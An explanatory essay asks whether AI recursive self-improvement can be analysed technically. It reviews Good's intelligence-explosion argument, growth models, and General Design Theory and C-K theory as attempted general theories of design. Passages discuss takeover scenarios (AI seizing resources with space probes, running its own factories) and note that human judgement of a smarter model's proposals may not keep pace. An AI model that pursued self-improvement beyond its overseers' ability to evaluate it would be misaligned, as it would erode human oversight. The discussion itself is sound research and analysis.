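# Can Recursive Self-Improvement Be Analysed Technically? The "Philosophers' Stone" Problem in Artificial General Intelligence

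## What the question is and why forecasts depend on it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system designs a better AI system, which then designs a better one. Computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1960s, mostly as a distant possibility. In 2026 start-ups set out to build it, and the largest AI companies now treat it as a near prospect. RSI matters to forecasts of take-off, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about whether take-off would last months or decades, and some expect an intelligence explosion, a take-off in which each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

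All these forecasts assume something, often implicitly, about how a human or machine designer gets from one AI system to a better one. The question is whether anyone can analyse that step technically, with definitions, proofs and measurements, at least in principle.

### Good's argument and its hidden premise

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided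 it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The argument treats machine design as a single activity, like chess or mental arithmetic, that a more intelligent being does better. If so, a machine that by definition beats people at everything also beats them at design. But this doesn't establish how much better each new machine will be or how long it will take to arrive, so machines could keep improving without an explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and designs a successor that scores 110. The successor designs one that scores 115, the next scores 117.5, and each gain is half the last. Every machine is a better designer than its parent, as Good requires, but none ever reaches 120. Or suppose every gain is 10 points but takes twice as long as the one before. Ability then rises forever, but more and more slowly.

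To get one, Good needs a further premise about how much design ability a given increase in intelligence produces, which the philosopher David Chalmers later called the "proportionality thesis". Good comes closest to supplying it when he remarks that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, then "at double the cost" it could probably be ultraintelligent, but he doesn't derive this. He also declines to speculate about how later machines would design their successors, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

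*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011) defends Good's conclusion but narrows his premise by adding the condition that the AI must be smart enough to understand its own design. A machine with enough general intelligence to run a household might be of no use in an AI laboratory, since the same is true of some people.

### A team, a model and a list of changes

An example will help to fix the terms. Suppose a team maintains a language model, a program that learns from a great deal of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions and write code. The team wants the next version to solve more programming problems for the same computing bill. It has a list of 20 possible changes to the training: a cleaner mix of text, say, or a different rule for adjusting the model's internal numbers. Each change can go in or stay out, which makes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible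 recipes. Those recipes are the team's design space, the set of all candidate designs that a designer could in principle consider. (The real space is far larger, because someone may think of a twenty-first change.)

The design process is the steps a designer takes to get from a statement of what a thing should do to a description of a thing that does it. Here the team guesses which changes might help, trains small, cheap models with and without each one, keeps the ones that help, checks that they still help when combined, and commits to one expensive full-size run.

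The current model could do some of this work by writing the test code, reading the results and proposing the twenty-first change. Whether that counts as RSI depends on what the next version is better at. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a definition from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which an improvement must increase the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at some task. If the next version solves more programming puzzles but is no better at choosing training changes, the team has made ordinary progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that the loop can run through people, several AI agents, automated tests and a computing cluster, and need not be one program rewriting its own code.

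*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three routes by which such a loop could work. The first is better code and designs. The second is data, such as worked solutions and tools, that AI systems leave behind for the next generation to learn from or look up. The third is division of labour among many AI agents, where the savings allow more agents and finer specialisation. All three might operate at once, which makes it harder to describe the process of improvement with a single formula. Genewein and colleagues think that weak loops, with people still in them, are already running, and Anthropic reports that its model writes most of the code the company merges.

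The loop is easy to start. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes using a single prompt, as an ordinary user, to ask a commercial AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The system did so without further help, and when Conitzer asked for improvements, it tried several, some apparently with success. The resulting model was far less capable than the system that built it. A model that can carry out every step of the team's routine may still be unable to build a better model than itself, at least with the small amount of computing power an ordinary user gets.

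### The philosophers' stone

Alchemists looked for the philosophers' stone, a single substance that would turn any base metal into gold. A general theory of design would similarly provide one method for improving any design, whether of a bridge, a drug or a training recipe. Since people also design methods of designing, the method would apply to itself, and a designer could use it to become a better designer. Such a theory would be desirable because it could do so much, but that is also a reason to be suspicious of it.

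Other writers have used the philosophers' stone to make different points. Bill Benzon, partway through reading Kevin Kelly's article "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", wondered on the blog New Savanna (2022) whether superintelligence is the modern philosophers' stone. He doubted whether such a being belongs to the real world, not whether design has a theory. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, in remarks reported by VentureBeat, compared the stone to training, which extracts the secrets of the data into the network. Just before that, he made a remark more relevant to the example: "what we build is a process which builds the thing". The team writes a recipe that produces the model when run on data. The team can know every line of the recipe and still have to run it to find out what model it produces.

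The history of the philosophers' stone shows that forecasters need to know how much a process yields, as well as whether it is possible. No chemical reaction turns lead into gold. Physicists have made gold from other metals in particle accelerators, but the yield for a given effort is close to nothing, and the quantities are too small to be worth anything. Someone who knew only that transmutation is possible would badly misjudge the future price of gold.

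### Three things an analysis could deliver

An existence result states that a suitable or better design exists, or that some process reaches one, without specifying how long that takes. The team can easily prove one. Its list of recipes is finite, so if it trains a small model on every recipe and keeps the best, it must end up with the best small model on the list. If the recipes are all the combinations of 20 possible changes, this takes a little under three years at 1,000 trial runs a day. With 40 possible changes, the same proof holds, but the search takes about three million years.

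A guarantee is a proof that a particular change makes a system better by a stated measure. Suppose the current model rewrites the routine that multiplies large tables of numbers during training, and proves that the new routine gives the same answers in fewer steps. The team can adopt it without a trial run. But the proof doesn't show how long the next such rewrite will take, or whether there is another to find. It also covers only the stated measure, and fewer steps in one routine may add nothing to the model's ability to do research.

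A rate result is a statement of how fast designs improve for a given amount of effort, for example that each doubling of trial runs has cut the computing needed by a tenth. It may be a theorem, but is more often a measured regularity, which can fail outside the range of the measurements. Still, a forecast of take-off needs a rate result because it is a claim about time, and existence results and guarantees don't connect improvement with effort and so with time.

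An early growth model shows how much forecasts depend on the assumed rate of improvement. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. It contains a community of computer scientists, part human and part AI, whose size C starts at 1. Spending R buys more AI researchers, at x units of computing per dollar, so C grows by R times x each year. The community also makes computing cheaper: x, which likewise starts at 1, doubles every four years at the community's starting size and twice as fast when the community is twice as large. Because growth in each quantity speeds up growth in the other, C reaches infinity after 4.62 years if R is 1, after 11.11 years if R is 0.1 and after 21.51 years if R is 0.01. Sandberg does not take such infinities literally, and reads them as signs that some factor outside the model will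 take over near that point. The dates depend on the assumption that twice as many researchers halve the doubling time, a claim about the rate of improvement that the model takes as given.

Small changes in an assumption of this kind have enormous effects. Sandberg discusses the general equation dX/dt = gX^φ, in which X is the stock of knowledge, g is a constant and the exponent φ determines how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the growth of new knowledge. Good's argument is equally compatible with φ values of 0.9, 1 and 1.1. If g and the starting value of X are both 1, then after 10 units of time X is 1,024 when φ is 0.9, about 22,000 when φ is 1, and infinite when φ is 1.1.

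In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) argues that defenders of the hypothesis have not supported the growth assumptions behind their claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Loosemore, on the other side, concedes something close to this. He says the first AI able to redesign itself might double its intelligence in five years or in two months, and that a fairly minor difference in the underlying processes could decide which. The gap between those timescales would matter a great deal to a government trying to prepare.

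### Impossible in principle, or not yet done

We may lack a good rate result because nobody has found one or because finding one is impossible. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) makes a similar distinction about the intelligence explosion itself. He sets aside objections that an explosion is impossible in principle, such as those based on Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal proof, and takes up the quantitative question of whether using improvements in thinking to make further improvements keeps producing gains.

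A claim that design cannot be analysed is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of analysis it excludes. A theorem might show that no method can find the best improvement to every possible design, but a method could still work well on training recipes. A theorem might also rule out exact prediction but still allow a bound. In thermodynamics, for example, Carnot's principle caps the efficiency of every heat engine running between two given temperatures, including engines that nobody has invented yet, and an engineer can apply it without knowing how the engine works.

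Good's remark about unguessable principles suggests a broader objection, that one would have to be a superior designer's equal to analyse its designs. This is plausible for predicting the designs themselves, but much less so for predicting how fast they improve. A beginner who cannot predict a grandmaster's moves can still predict who will win. However, the beginner relies on the grandmaster's record, and there is no record of machines that are better than people at designing machines. Sandberg notes that long-run data on technological and economic growth can probably neither support nor refute models of an intelligence explosion. The objection therefore still has some force, because the evidence is missing.

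Researchers have long known about the gap. After reviewing more than a dozen models of runaway growth, Sandberg complained of "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". He called this perhaps the most important and hardest problem in the subject, because solving it seemed to require an understanding of superhuman minds in general, "or at least a way to bound their capacities and growth rates". Solomonoff's model, for example, treats AI systems as extra researchers of the familiar kind and does not include one mind designing a cleverer one. Yudkowsky quoted Sandberg's complaint in 2013 and agreed that nobody had formally modelled smarter agents producing still smarter ones.

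Thirteen years later, Genewein and colleagues still describe the dynamics of RSI as "poorly understood". They propose that researchers look for a rate result in the form of "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would predict from the first data points when a run of self-improvement will level off and how high it will get. They also identify an obstacle to sustained improvement. Once the model is a better researcher than the people around it, someone or something still has to judge whether its proposed changes are good, and no one yet knows how to scale up that judgement as fast as the proposals.

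Conitzer's complaint, from November 2026, is broader. In October he joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, to list the conditions under which starting RSI would make sense. The group's conditions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members were picturing different events. RSI might fizzle out, or it might produce a stronger version of today's AI that is confined mostly to computers, an AI that builds and runs its own factories, or one whose thinking people could no longer follow at all. He doubts that anyone has thought hard about which of these to expect, and concludes that there are no clear frameworks even for discussing the outcomes. One group at an event for people worried about AI is weak evidence about the whole field, but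 it is fair evidence that informed people do not share a model of RSI.

A rate result would answer only part of this complaint, because the group would learn how fast ability grows but not what a very able system would do. Conitzer's calculation shows why even a partial answer would be useful. Two parties each decide whether to start RSI. A party that starts gets a benefit of 1, but each process started does both parties an expected damage of unknown size. If the damage is 1/4, both start and both gain. If it is 3/4, each does better by starting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had started, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is 3/2, starting is a mistake even for a party that cares only about itself. But if two processes are no more dangerous than one, a party that expects the other to start suffers no extra damage by starting too, so at 3/2 both may start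 although both would prefer that neither did.

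## General Design Theory

The most literal attempt at a general theory of design came from mechanical engineering. Hiroyuki Yoshikawa of the University of Tokyo published General Design Theory in Japanese in 1979 and in English in 1981. He wanted to explain the human ability to design and to put design knowledge into a form that computers could use. He intended the theory to apply to every branch of engineering. In *A Note on General Design Theory and Abstract Design Theory*, Kikuchi writes that the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who looked for properties of language in general rather than of any one language, probably influenced this aim.

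In *Extended General Design Theory* (1986), Tomiyama and Yoshikawa revised the theory with computer-aided design (CAD) programs in mind. Engineers use these programs to draw and check parts, and many researchers were trying to give them some intelligence. Tomiyama and Yoshikawa thought that case-by-case efforts were failing and that the builders needed a guiding principle, so their theory was partly meant for machines that help with design.

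### Three worlds and three axioms

Tomiyama and Yoshikawa distinguish three worlds. The real world contains concrete things. The conceptual world contains people's thoughts about those things and may differ from person to person. The logical world contains symbols, such as drawings, formulas and written specifications. A designer starts with an idea in the conceptual world, turns it into drawings in the logical world and ends with a thing in the real world. A physicist starts from real things, forms concepts of them and ends with equations. Yoshikawa's 1981 paper covered only the step from ideas to drawings, and their 1986 paper adds the real world.

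In General Design Theory, an entity is anything that has existed, exists now or will exist. An attribute is a property that people can observe by scientific means, such as weight or shape. A function is what an entity does in some circumstance. Attributes and functions both sort entities into categories, such as things heavier than a kilogram or things that keep the rain off.

The axiom of recognition is that people can recognise or describe any entity by its attributes or by other categories. Under the axiom of correspondence, entities and concepts match one to one. Because entities include future ones, anyone whose knowledge satisfied this second axiom would already have a concept of everything that people will ever make. Tomiyama and Yoshikawa accept that only a "superman" could know so much and present the axiom as an ideal.

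According to the axiom of operation, the categories form a topology. This means they include the category of everything, the empty category, the overlap of any two categories and the union of any number of categories. For example, the overlap of "heavier than a kilogram" and "keeps the rain off" is "heavier than a kilogram and keeps the rain off". A designer can therefore combine desired properties using set operations.

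Kikuchi points out that only the third axiom contributes much mathematically, and asks why human concepts should obey exactly these rules. In a topology, combining any number of categories, even infinitely many, gives another category, but the overlap of categories is guaranteed to be a category only when there are finitely many of them. Nobody has explained which feature of concepts this reflects. Kikuchi suspects that Yoshikawa mainly wanted a way to express that some things are more alike than others.

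### Five lamps

Suppose that the whole world of lamps consists of these five.

| Lamp | Attributes | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| Candle | flame | works in a power cut; portable while lit |
| Torch | battery | works in a power cut; portable while lit; safe near curtains |
| Desk lamp | mains cable | safe near curtains |
| Ceiling light | mains cable; fixed to the building | safe near curtains; lights a whole room |
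| Emergency light | battery; mains cable; fixed to the building | works in a power cut; safe near curtains; lights a whole room |

A customer wants a lamp that works in a power cut and is safe near curtains. The candle, the torch and the emergency light work in a power cut, and every lamp except the candle is safe near curtains. These two groups overlap in the torch and the emergency light, which are also the only lamps with a battery. The designer has now translated two functions into one attribute, and can tell the workshop to fit a battery. If the customer also wants to carry the lamp while it is lit, only the torch remains, and the description becomes "a battery and no mains cable".

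Tomiyama and Yoshikawa define designing as this step from functions to attributes. In Kikuchi's formula, the designer is given a set of wanted functions and must find a set of attributes such that everything with all of those attributes also has all of those functions.

With a short list, such a match can be an accident. All the battery lamps in the table work in a power cut, but a mains lamp whose battery only runs its clock would not. *A Critical Review of General Design Theory* (Reich, 1995) shows the same problem with a set of eight chairs. The two that are easy to move and hold the sitter's back in place are the two with wheels and a back support, which makes sense. They are also the two that are light and have legs. That description is equally correct, but it doesn't explain why these chairs meet both requirements.

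On Kikuchi's reading, Yoshikawa wanted to avoid analysing the "if" in "if a lamp has a battery, it works in a power cut", and replaced it with a statement about a list: everything on the list with a battery also works in a power cut. The two statements are equivalent only if the list contains everything that could exist, which is why the axiom of correspondence has to be so strong.

### A designer who knows everything

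Tomiyama and Yoshikawa call the superman's knowledge ideal knowledge. It describes every entity without ambiguity, so any two different entities can be placed in separate categories with no members in common. According to Theorem 9, a designer with ideal knowledge has the solution as soon as the specification is stated. In the lamp example, the three wishes are enough to identify the torch, so designing amounts to looking it up in a complete catalogue.

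Theorem 9 resembles a result about the rate of design, and Tomiyama and Yoshikawa speak of "an infinite design speed". But the speed is infinite because they assume that the designer already has the answer.

No lamp in the table is both portable and able to light a whole room. From this empty overlap the superman would conclude that nobody will ever make such a lamp, while an ordinary designer would conclude only that the table is incomplete, since a strong camping lantern would meet both requirements.

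### Designing with finite knowledge

Real designers have limited memory and work at a limited speed. Tomiyama and Yoshikawa list the resulting problems. Some categories contain no known example, and some things cannot be told apart with the available categories. Designers combine categories incorrectly, or would need forever to finish narrowing them down. Above all, they often don't know which attributes produce which functions. By Theorem 13, the immediate process of Theorem 9 therefore does not work with real knowledge.

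Under Theorem 14, a designer with real knowledge can design if and only if some rule links the categories of function directly to the categories of attribute, without passing through the entities. Engineers have many such rules. For example, an engineer who wants a kettle element to give 2,000 watts on a 230-volt supply can use the formula R = V²/P, where R is the element's resistance, V the voltage and P the power, to find that the resistance should be about 26 ohms, without needing a list of existing kettles. Tomiyama and Yoshikawa think that real designers need equations or something equivalent.

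Theorem 14 allows design wherever a direct rule exists. It excludes only a method that works for any function without such a rule, and that method was the philosophers' stone. Tomiyama and Yoshikawa nevertheless read the theorem as showing that design in general is impossible. Their reasoning here is also loose, since they concede that introducing finite knowledge contradicted their own axioms and removed the basis for further deduction. The two theorems are better evidence of where the ideal guarantee stops holding than of what real designers cannot do.

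They respond by removing from the set of conceivable things everything that contradicts known physical laws, such as perpetual motion machines. They then assume, as Hypothesis 1, that the remaining set is compact with respect to those laws, so a finite number of laws can describe anything in it. The three axioms hold again within this smaller set.

Suppose a design must meet an endless list of demands that include their own limits, such as "at least 1 kilogram". Compactness guarantees that if every finite selection from the list can be met, a single thing can meet the whole list. Without compactness this can fail. If machines could have any finite weight, some machine would meet any finite number of the demands "at least 1 kilogram", "at least 2 kilograms" and so on, but no machine would meet them all. Hypothesis 1 rules out such cases, and Tomiyama and Yoshikawa derive from it that every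 measurable property has a maximum and a minimum. For example, they argue that nobody can build an infinitely heavy machine, because the weight of the Earth sets a limit.

They can now prove Theorem 22, that a designer with real knowledge can find a solution for any feasible specification. The designer puts the demands in order and, after each one, picks any object that meets all the demands so far. With the lamps, the picks might be the candle, then the emergency light, then the torch. In a large space the picks might never settle, but compactness ensures that they keep returning, ever more closely, to at least one object. The designer keeps only the picks that close in on this object and takes it as the solution.

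Theorem 29 describes a process closer to how engineers work. A metamodel is a description that uses a finite number of attributes, for instance "a lamp with a battery". The designer adds attributes one at a time, checking the result each time, so that the description becomes "a lamp with a battery, under 300 grams, with a lens". If this continues indefinitely, the descriptions converge on a single entity. Real designers stop after finitely many steps, and Tomiyama and Yoshikawa accept that the result is an approximation.

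Stepwise refinement works only if the metamodels are fine enough to separate designs that perform the wanted function from those that don't. Reich gives the example of looking among eight chairs for one that nobody can move. A model of how the parts can travel shows that two of the chairs are immovable because they hang from a support. A model of forces shows that two chairs, including one of the hanging ones, are too heavy to push. A designer with neither model could not connect "immovable" to anything in a drawing.

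### What the proof leaves out

Theorem 22 is a limited existence result. Tomiyama and Yoshikawa define a feasible specification as one that at least one object satisfies, so the theorem assumes that a solution exists and adds that a sequence of chosen objects can converge. Reich reports having checked the theory's proofs and found them correct, but the proof of Theorem 22 leaves open whether the limit of the sequence meets the specification. For example, if the specification requires an object to weigh more than a kilogram, a sequence of objects that all meet it can converge to one that weighs exactly a kilogram and doesn't.

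The proof also relies on a selection function, a rule that chooses which picks to keep. Tomiyama and Yoshikawa use the axiom of choice to infer that such a function exists, without constructing one. Under this principle of set theory, one can always select a member from each set in a collection, even with no rule for doing so. They add that each designer has a different selection function, which explains why designers given the same specification produce different things. Reich compares the function to a designer's style. It must also include the designer's skill, because good designers differ from poor ones in what they try next and what they keep.

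The theorem does not limit the number of picks or the resources each one takes. Tomiyama and Yoshikawa come closest to giving a rate in Theorem 32, by which one can define a distance between any two entities. They remark that one could then measure how fast a design converges. But the theorem guarantees only that some distance exists, and the measured speed depends on which one the designer uses. Suppose successive drafts lie 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 from the goal on one scale. On another scale, with the same ordering of drafts and the same convergent sequences, those drafts can lie 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 away. After ten drafts, the remaining gap is 1/1,024 on the first scale and 1/11 on the second. Tomiyama and Yoshikawa admit that they have no reasonable way of choosing a scale for all attributes. They also list the finite speed of real designers among the limits that still need attention after Hypothesis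 1.

Later work addressed parts of the problem. *A Methodology of Intelligent CAD using a Metric Space Concept (2nd Report)* (Taura and Yoshikawa, 1991) proposes a policy that uses distances between functions to reach a solution. The *3rd Report* (1992) considers distances between concepts in terms of the efficiency of thinking, which is closer to a question about the resources needed.

Computation is a difficulty even when everything is finite. Five distinguishable lamps allow 2⁵, or 32, categories, Reich's eight chairs allow 256, and fifty objects allow more than a thousand trillion. Reich warns that a program built directly on the theory could need too much memory and processing to be practical, although refining with a few attributes at a time reduces the burden.

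Kikuchi has a more basic objection, known as the paradox of General Design Theory. Nobody needs to design if they have ideal knowledge, and the axioms fail for real knowledge, so the theory seems to apply to no actual designing. Kikuchi argues that Hypothesis 1 does not fully remove the paradox. If the solution lies in the restricted set of feasible things, stating the specification completes the design, just as it does with ideal knowledge. If the solution lies outside that set, it does not help that the axioms hold inside the set.

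One can reply to the first half of this dilemma that a solution can be in the set although nobody has found it. When the team that maintains a language model decides what counts as the best of its 1,048,576 training recipes, it has also settled, in a sense, which recipe is best, but it still needs nearly three years of trials to find it. This reply leaves finite designers something to do, but it doesn't explain how they do it, since the theorems contain no account of searching. Kikuchi makes a similar point at the end of the note, and wonders whether the mathematics of design will keep approaching discovery without ever describing it.

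Mishima and Kikuchi (2005), in *General Design Theory and Genetic Epistemology*, suggest a gentler interpretation, in which a single act of design uses both kinds of knowledge. For example, a lamp maker might draw on both a memory of existing torches and an equation for battery life. Mishima and Kikuchi call for an extension of the theory that covers the two together, but do not supply one.

### Reich's review

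By 1995, more than thirteen years after the English version appeared, hardly anyone had used the theory except its developers. Reich thinks that the word "general" and the size of Yoshikawa's aims may have put researchers off, and that the mathematics looked harder than it was. But he also finds that the theory cannot adequately describe real design.

One reason is that no realistic field of design has knowledge arranged as a perfect topology. Another is that designers seldom begin with a complete and consistent specification. They spend much of their time rewriting it as they learn about possible designs. Reich expects the theory to work best in mature fields, where engineers have elaborate categories and good models, and design can be as simple as choosing from a catalogue.

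The theory also has little room for invention. None of the eight chairs combines good looks, easy movement and back support. A designer might get such a chair by adding a brake to an existing one, but Reich notes that finding the missing feature is a creative act, which the theory does not cover. In the ideal version of the theory, the improved chair was already on the list. *A Systematic Approach of Design Theories Using Generativeness and Robustness* (Hatchuel, Le Masson and colleagues, 2011) therefore calls the theory's method purely combinatorial, with little generativity, the capacity to produce things not already contained in existing knowledge.

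Reich tries several ways to weaken the axioms so that they fit real design, and finds that the easy ones make little difference. Yoshikawa had suggested that human designers organise their knowledge as a hierarchy, but Reich observes that a hierarchy is not enough to prove any of the theory's interesting results. The theory's theorems describe an ideal world because its axioms are so strong, and it is unclear whether realistic axioms would lead to any useful theorems.

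Reich advises treating the theory as a model, an approximation that serves some purpose, and testing its recommendations for CAD programs by experiment. For example, a program can store a list of the things that have each property or a list of the properties of each thing. The axioms favour the first method, which makes it easy to add new facts and notice similar designs. Tomiyama and Yoshikawa grant that the second is more practical on a computer. Reich proposes using the first for early, exploratory work and the second for detailed drawings, which researchers could test on real tasks.

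Some systems already embodied such ideas. Tomiyama's colleagues built a language for recording design knowledge that mixed the two methods, and engineers used its principles to design self-maintaining machines, including a patented photocopier prototype. Reich would count the success of such systems as support for the theory's guidelines. That support is weak unless someone compares these systems with similar ones built without the theory, because good engineers may succeed without it.

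Tomiyama (1994), in *From general design theory to knowledge-intensive engineering*, which predates Reich's review, compared the theory with experiments on how people design. The two agreed in principle, but the comparison exposed problems, and Tomiyama proposed a new model of stepwise refinement that fitted the experiments better. *Modeling Design Processes* likewise describes the straight path from specification to solution as an ideal, a retrospective sketch of what happened. In practice, designers work by trial and error, returning to earlier points and remembering what was useful.

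### What the theory would need to describe AI design

Tomiyama and Yoshikawa wrote about machine parts, so applying their work to language models is an extrapolation. In the team's case, the entities are trained models and the functions are abilities, such as solving programming problems. The attributes are the training text, the training rules and the architecture (the layout of the network). Theorem 14 would then require a rule for getting from a desired ability to a recipe without passing through trained models.

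The team has nothing like the kettle formula and relies on its trial runs. Researchers do have partial rules, such as measured curves showing how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as the computing used to train it grows. These rules help the team decide how large a model to train, but they are much less useful for choosing among the 20 possible changes, and less useful still for predicting which recipe will produce a better AI researcher.

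Small trial runs could serve as metamodels. If they rank the recipes in the same order as full-size runs would, the team can refine its recipe step by step, much as in Theorem 29. But if a change helps only at full size, the small runs put good and bad recipes in the same category, and the team can't tell them apart without a full-size run. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

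A language model easily satisfies Hypothesis 1, because a short list of exactly known arithmetical rules determines everything it computes. But the only way to use these rules to find out what abilities a training recipe will produce is to run the training. An engineer can calculate a kettle's power without boiling any water, because Ohm's law deals directly with the quantities that matter to the buyer. For AI design, the theory would need similar laws relating training to ability, and they would have to hold for models that nobody has trained yet.

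Refinement also depends on continuity, meaning that a small change in the design makes only a small change in what the design does. Reich illustrates a failure of continuity with the curve 1 + sin(1/x). Near x = 0, a tiny change in x can swing the result from 0 to 2, so a designer who is nearly right may be no better off than one who is far away. The team would need evidence that abilities don't respond to recipes this way, at least over the range in which the team works.

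One result carries over without new laws. According to Theorem 34, every real design solution has unexpected functions, because a finite specification cannot settle everything a thing will do. A torch, for example, can also be used as a hammer. A specification such as "solves more programming problems for the same computing bill" leaves open nearly everything else the next model will do, including things its makers would not want.

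For RSI, the theory's main gap is its treatment of the selection function. Theorem 22 holds for every selection function, so it gives no way to tell a better designer from a worse one. Suppose only one of the 1,048,576 recipes meets the team's target. A designer who tries them in random order needs about 524,000 trials on average, or 524 days at 1,000 trials a day. A designer who can correctly reject 19 of every 20 recipes without a trial needs about 26 days. To describe the step from the first designer to the second, the theory would have to treat the selection function as a thing with attributes of its own and count the trials it saves. It would also need a rule for how much the second designer's advantage helps in producing a third.

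## C-K theory and other later theories of design

In General Design Theory, every lamp that people will ever make is already on an ideal designer's list. Armand Hatchuel and Benoit Weil of the École des Mines in Paris introduced C-K theory in 2003, assuming instead that designers aim at something partly unknown and find out what it is as they go. C stands for concepts and K for knowledge.

### A tyre without rubber

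Hatchuel and Weil (2007), in *Design as Forcing*, explain C-K theory through the project of making a tyre without rubber. The knowledge space, K, contains statements that the designers have settled, such as "all existing tyres contain rubber". The concept space, C, contains statements of the form "there exist objects with these properties" that K neither confirms nor rules out. "There exist tyres without rubber" is one, because every known tyre contains rubber but nothing in K rules out a tyre without it. If the designers knew the statement was true, they would already have the tyre, and if they knew it was false, they would give up.

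Hatchuel and Weil call such statements undecidable, although designers can settle them by learning more. In logic, by contrast, the term means that a fixed set of axioms can never settle the statement.

Designers use four operators, each named after the spaces where it begins and ends. They begin with K→C, taking the tyre from their knowledge and attaching "without rubber" to it. Next they use K→K, which is reasoning and research within what they know. For example, they study existing tyres and list what any tyre must do, whatever its material: carry the car, grip a wet road and absorb bumps. They then use K→C again to turn that list into a more specific concept, a tyre made of some unknown material that stretches and springs back in the cold.

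Designers use C→C to develop concepts from other concepts. Hatchuel and Weil's example is a car tyre of unusual shape, made of polymers and carbon fibres inside a metal structure. Designers use C→K to test a concept, for example by asking an expert or building a prototype. If the prototype cracks at −20 °C, that branch is closed, but K now contains a new fact about the polymer, which may suggest another branch. If a later prototype works, the concept becomes a true statement in K and the design is finished.

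The concepts form a tree, since each new property splits off a narrower concept from an earlier one. The solution is the first concept to become true, and the properties along the path from the root define it.

Hatchuel and Weil distinguish two kinds of branching. "A house with a red roof" only narrows the range of houses, because everyone knows that some roofs are red. "A tyre without rubber" would change what a tyre can be, which they call an expanding partition. C-K theory therefore has a specific place for generativity, which General Design Theory mostly lacks. A team that maintains a language model is only narrowing when it chooses among its 20 possible training changes, but if someone thinks of a twenty-first, the number of possible combinations of changes doubles to 2,097,152.

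### Forcing

Hatchuel and Weil say that designers who use the theory gain both control and creativity. Because these seem to conflict, Hatchuel and Weil looked to mathematics for a guarantee that designers could have both, and found a model in forcing, a method Paul Cohen invented in 1963. Cohen wanted to show that the standard axioms of set theory do not settle the continuum hypothesis, that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. He started from a collection of sets that obeys the axioms, called the ground model, and added new sets so that the larger collection still obeyed the axioms but the hypothesis failed.

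Endless sequences of 0s and 1s give a simple example. The ground model can be treated as a catalogue of such sequences. A mathematician specifies a sequence outside the catalogue piece by piece: first 0, then 01, then 011. The next digit can always be 0 or 1, so any piece can be extended to differ from any given sequence in the catalogue. A generic sequence differs from all of them, so it cannot be in the catalogue. It also meets every other requirement that can be expressed in the ground model and that can still be met whatever piece has been specified so far.

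This works only because every partial specification can be continued in at least two incompatible ways, which is called the splitting condition. If some partial specification allowed only one continuation from then on, the rules in the catalogue would determine the whole sequence, and the catalogue would already contain it. The counterpart in design is a firm whose knowledge dictates every choice. If its manual assigns one tyre to each weight of car, its designers will only ever produce the tyres in the manual.

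Hatchuel and Weil match C-K theory to forcing part by part. The knowledge space corresponds to the ground model, and the path through the tree corresponds to the chain of increasingly detailed specifications. They also see a counterpart to Cohen's proof that the axioms still hold in the extended model. A tyre without rubber breaks the old definition of a tyre, and perhaps that of a wheel, so designers must revise their definitions while keeping the rest coherent. A later paper, *Towards an ontology of design*, interprets forcing itself as a general design theory.

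Forcing corresponds to C-K theory more loosely than Hatchuel and Weil suggest when they say that it "warrants" the theory's creative process. Cohen's specification never ends, whereas real designs, as they admit in a footnote, have only finitely many conditions. They argue that a finished design path is generic along its own length, but this is trivially true of any chain with a last step. In set theory, forcing with such a chain adds nothing to the ground model, because its conditions no longer split into incompatible alternatives.

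Novelty also comes from a different source. The designers got their tyre by learning something new about a material, but a set theorist runs no experiments and works from a fixed ground model. Hatchuel and Weil recognise this difference and present the growth of knowledge as C-K theory's own contribution. They also acknowledge that forcing does not supply the right conditions for a desired result, which Cohen had to invent. So even in mathematics, the general method leaves the inventive step to the person using it.

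### How far C-K theory reaches

In *C-K design theory* (2009), Hatchuel and Weil call C-K "a unified Design theory". Choulier, Coatanéa and Forest dispute this in *The Engineering Design CK Theory* (2010). They find no fundamental logical defect and welcome the distinction between concepts and knowledge, but they think the theory covers only the first stage of design, when people come up with ideas. In one published example, designing a smart shopping trolley leads to a proposal for redesigning the whole supermarket. Nearly all the examples end with a principle of this kind, which nobody then builds, and leave out the engineer's later work of choosing dimensions, materials and manufacturing methods.

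Choulier and colleagues' most damaging objection is that C-K theory gives no criterion for choosing the next step. At any point a designer could add a property, remove one, switch to another branch, run a test or go and learn more. The theory also has no rule for stopping, though the economist Herbert Simon had proposed one decades earlier: search until something is good enough, and lower the standard if nothing is. They conclude that C-K theory at best describes early design and cannot guide it.

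They even doubt that the description is unique. One example is a blue machine that gives you energy and plays music when you caress it. A designer could start with a blue machine that gives energy and add the music, or start with a musical machine and add the rest. The two resulting concepts are logically the same but sit in different places in the tree. The tree therefore records how a designer arrived at an idea, and two designers with the same idea may have different trees.

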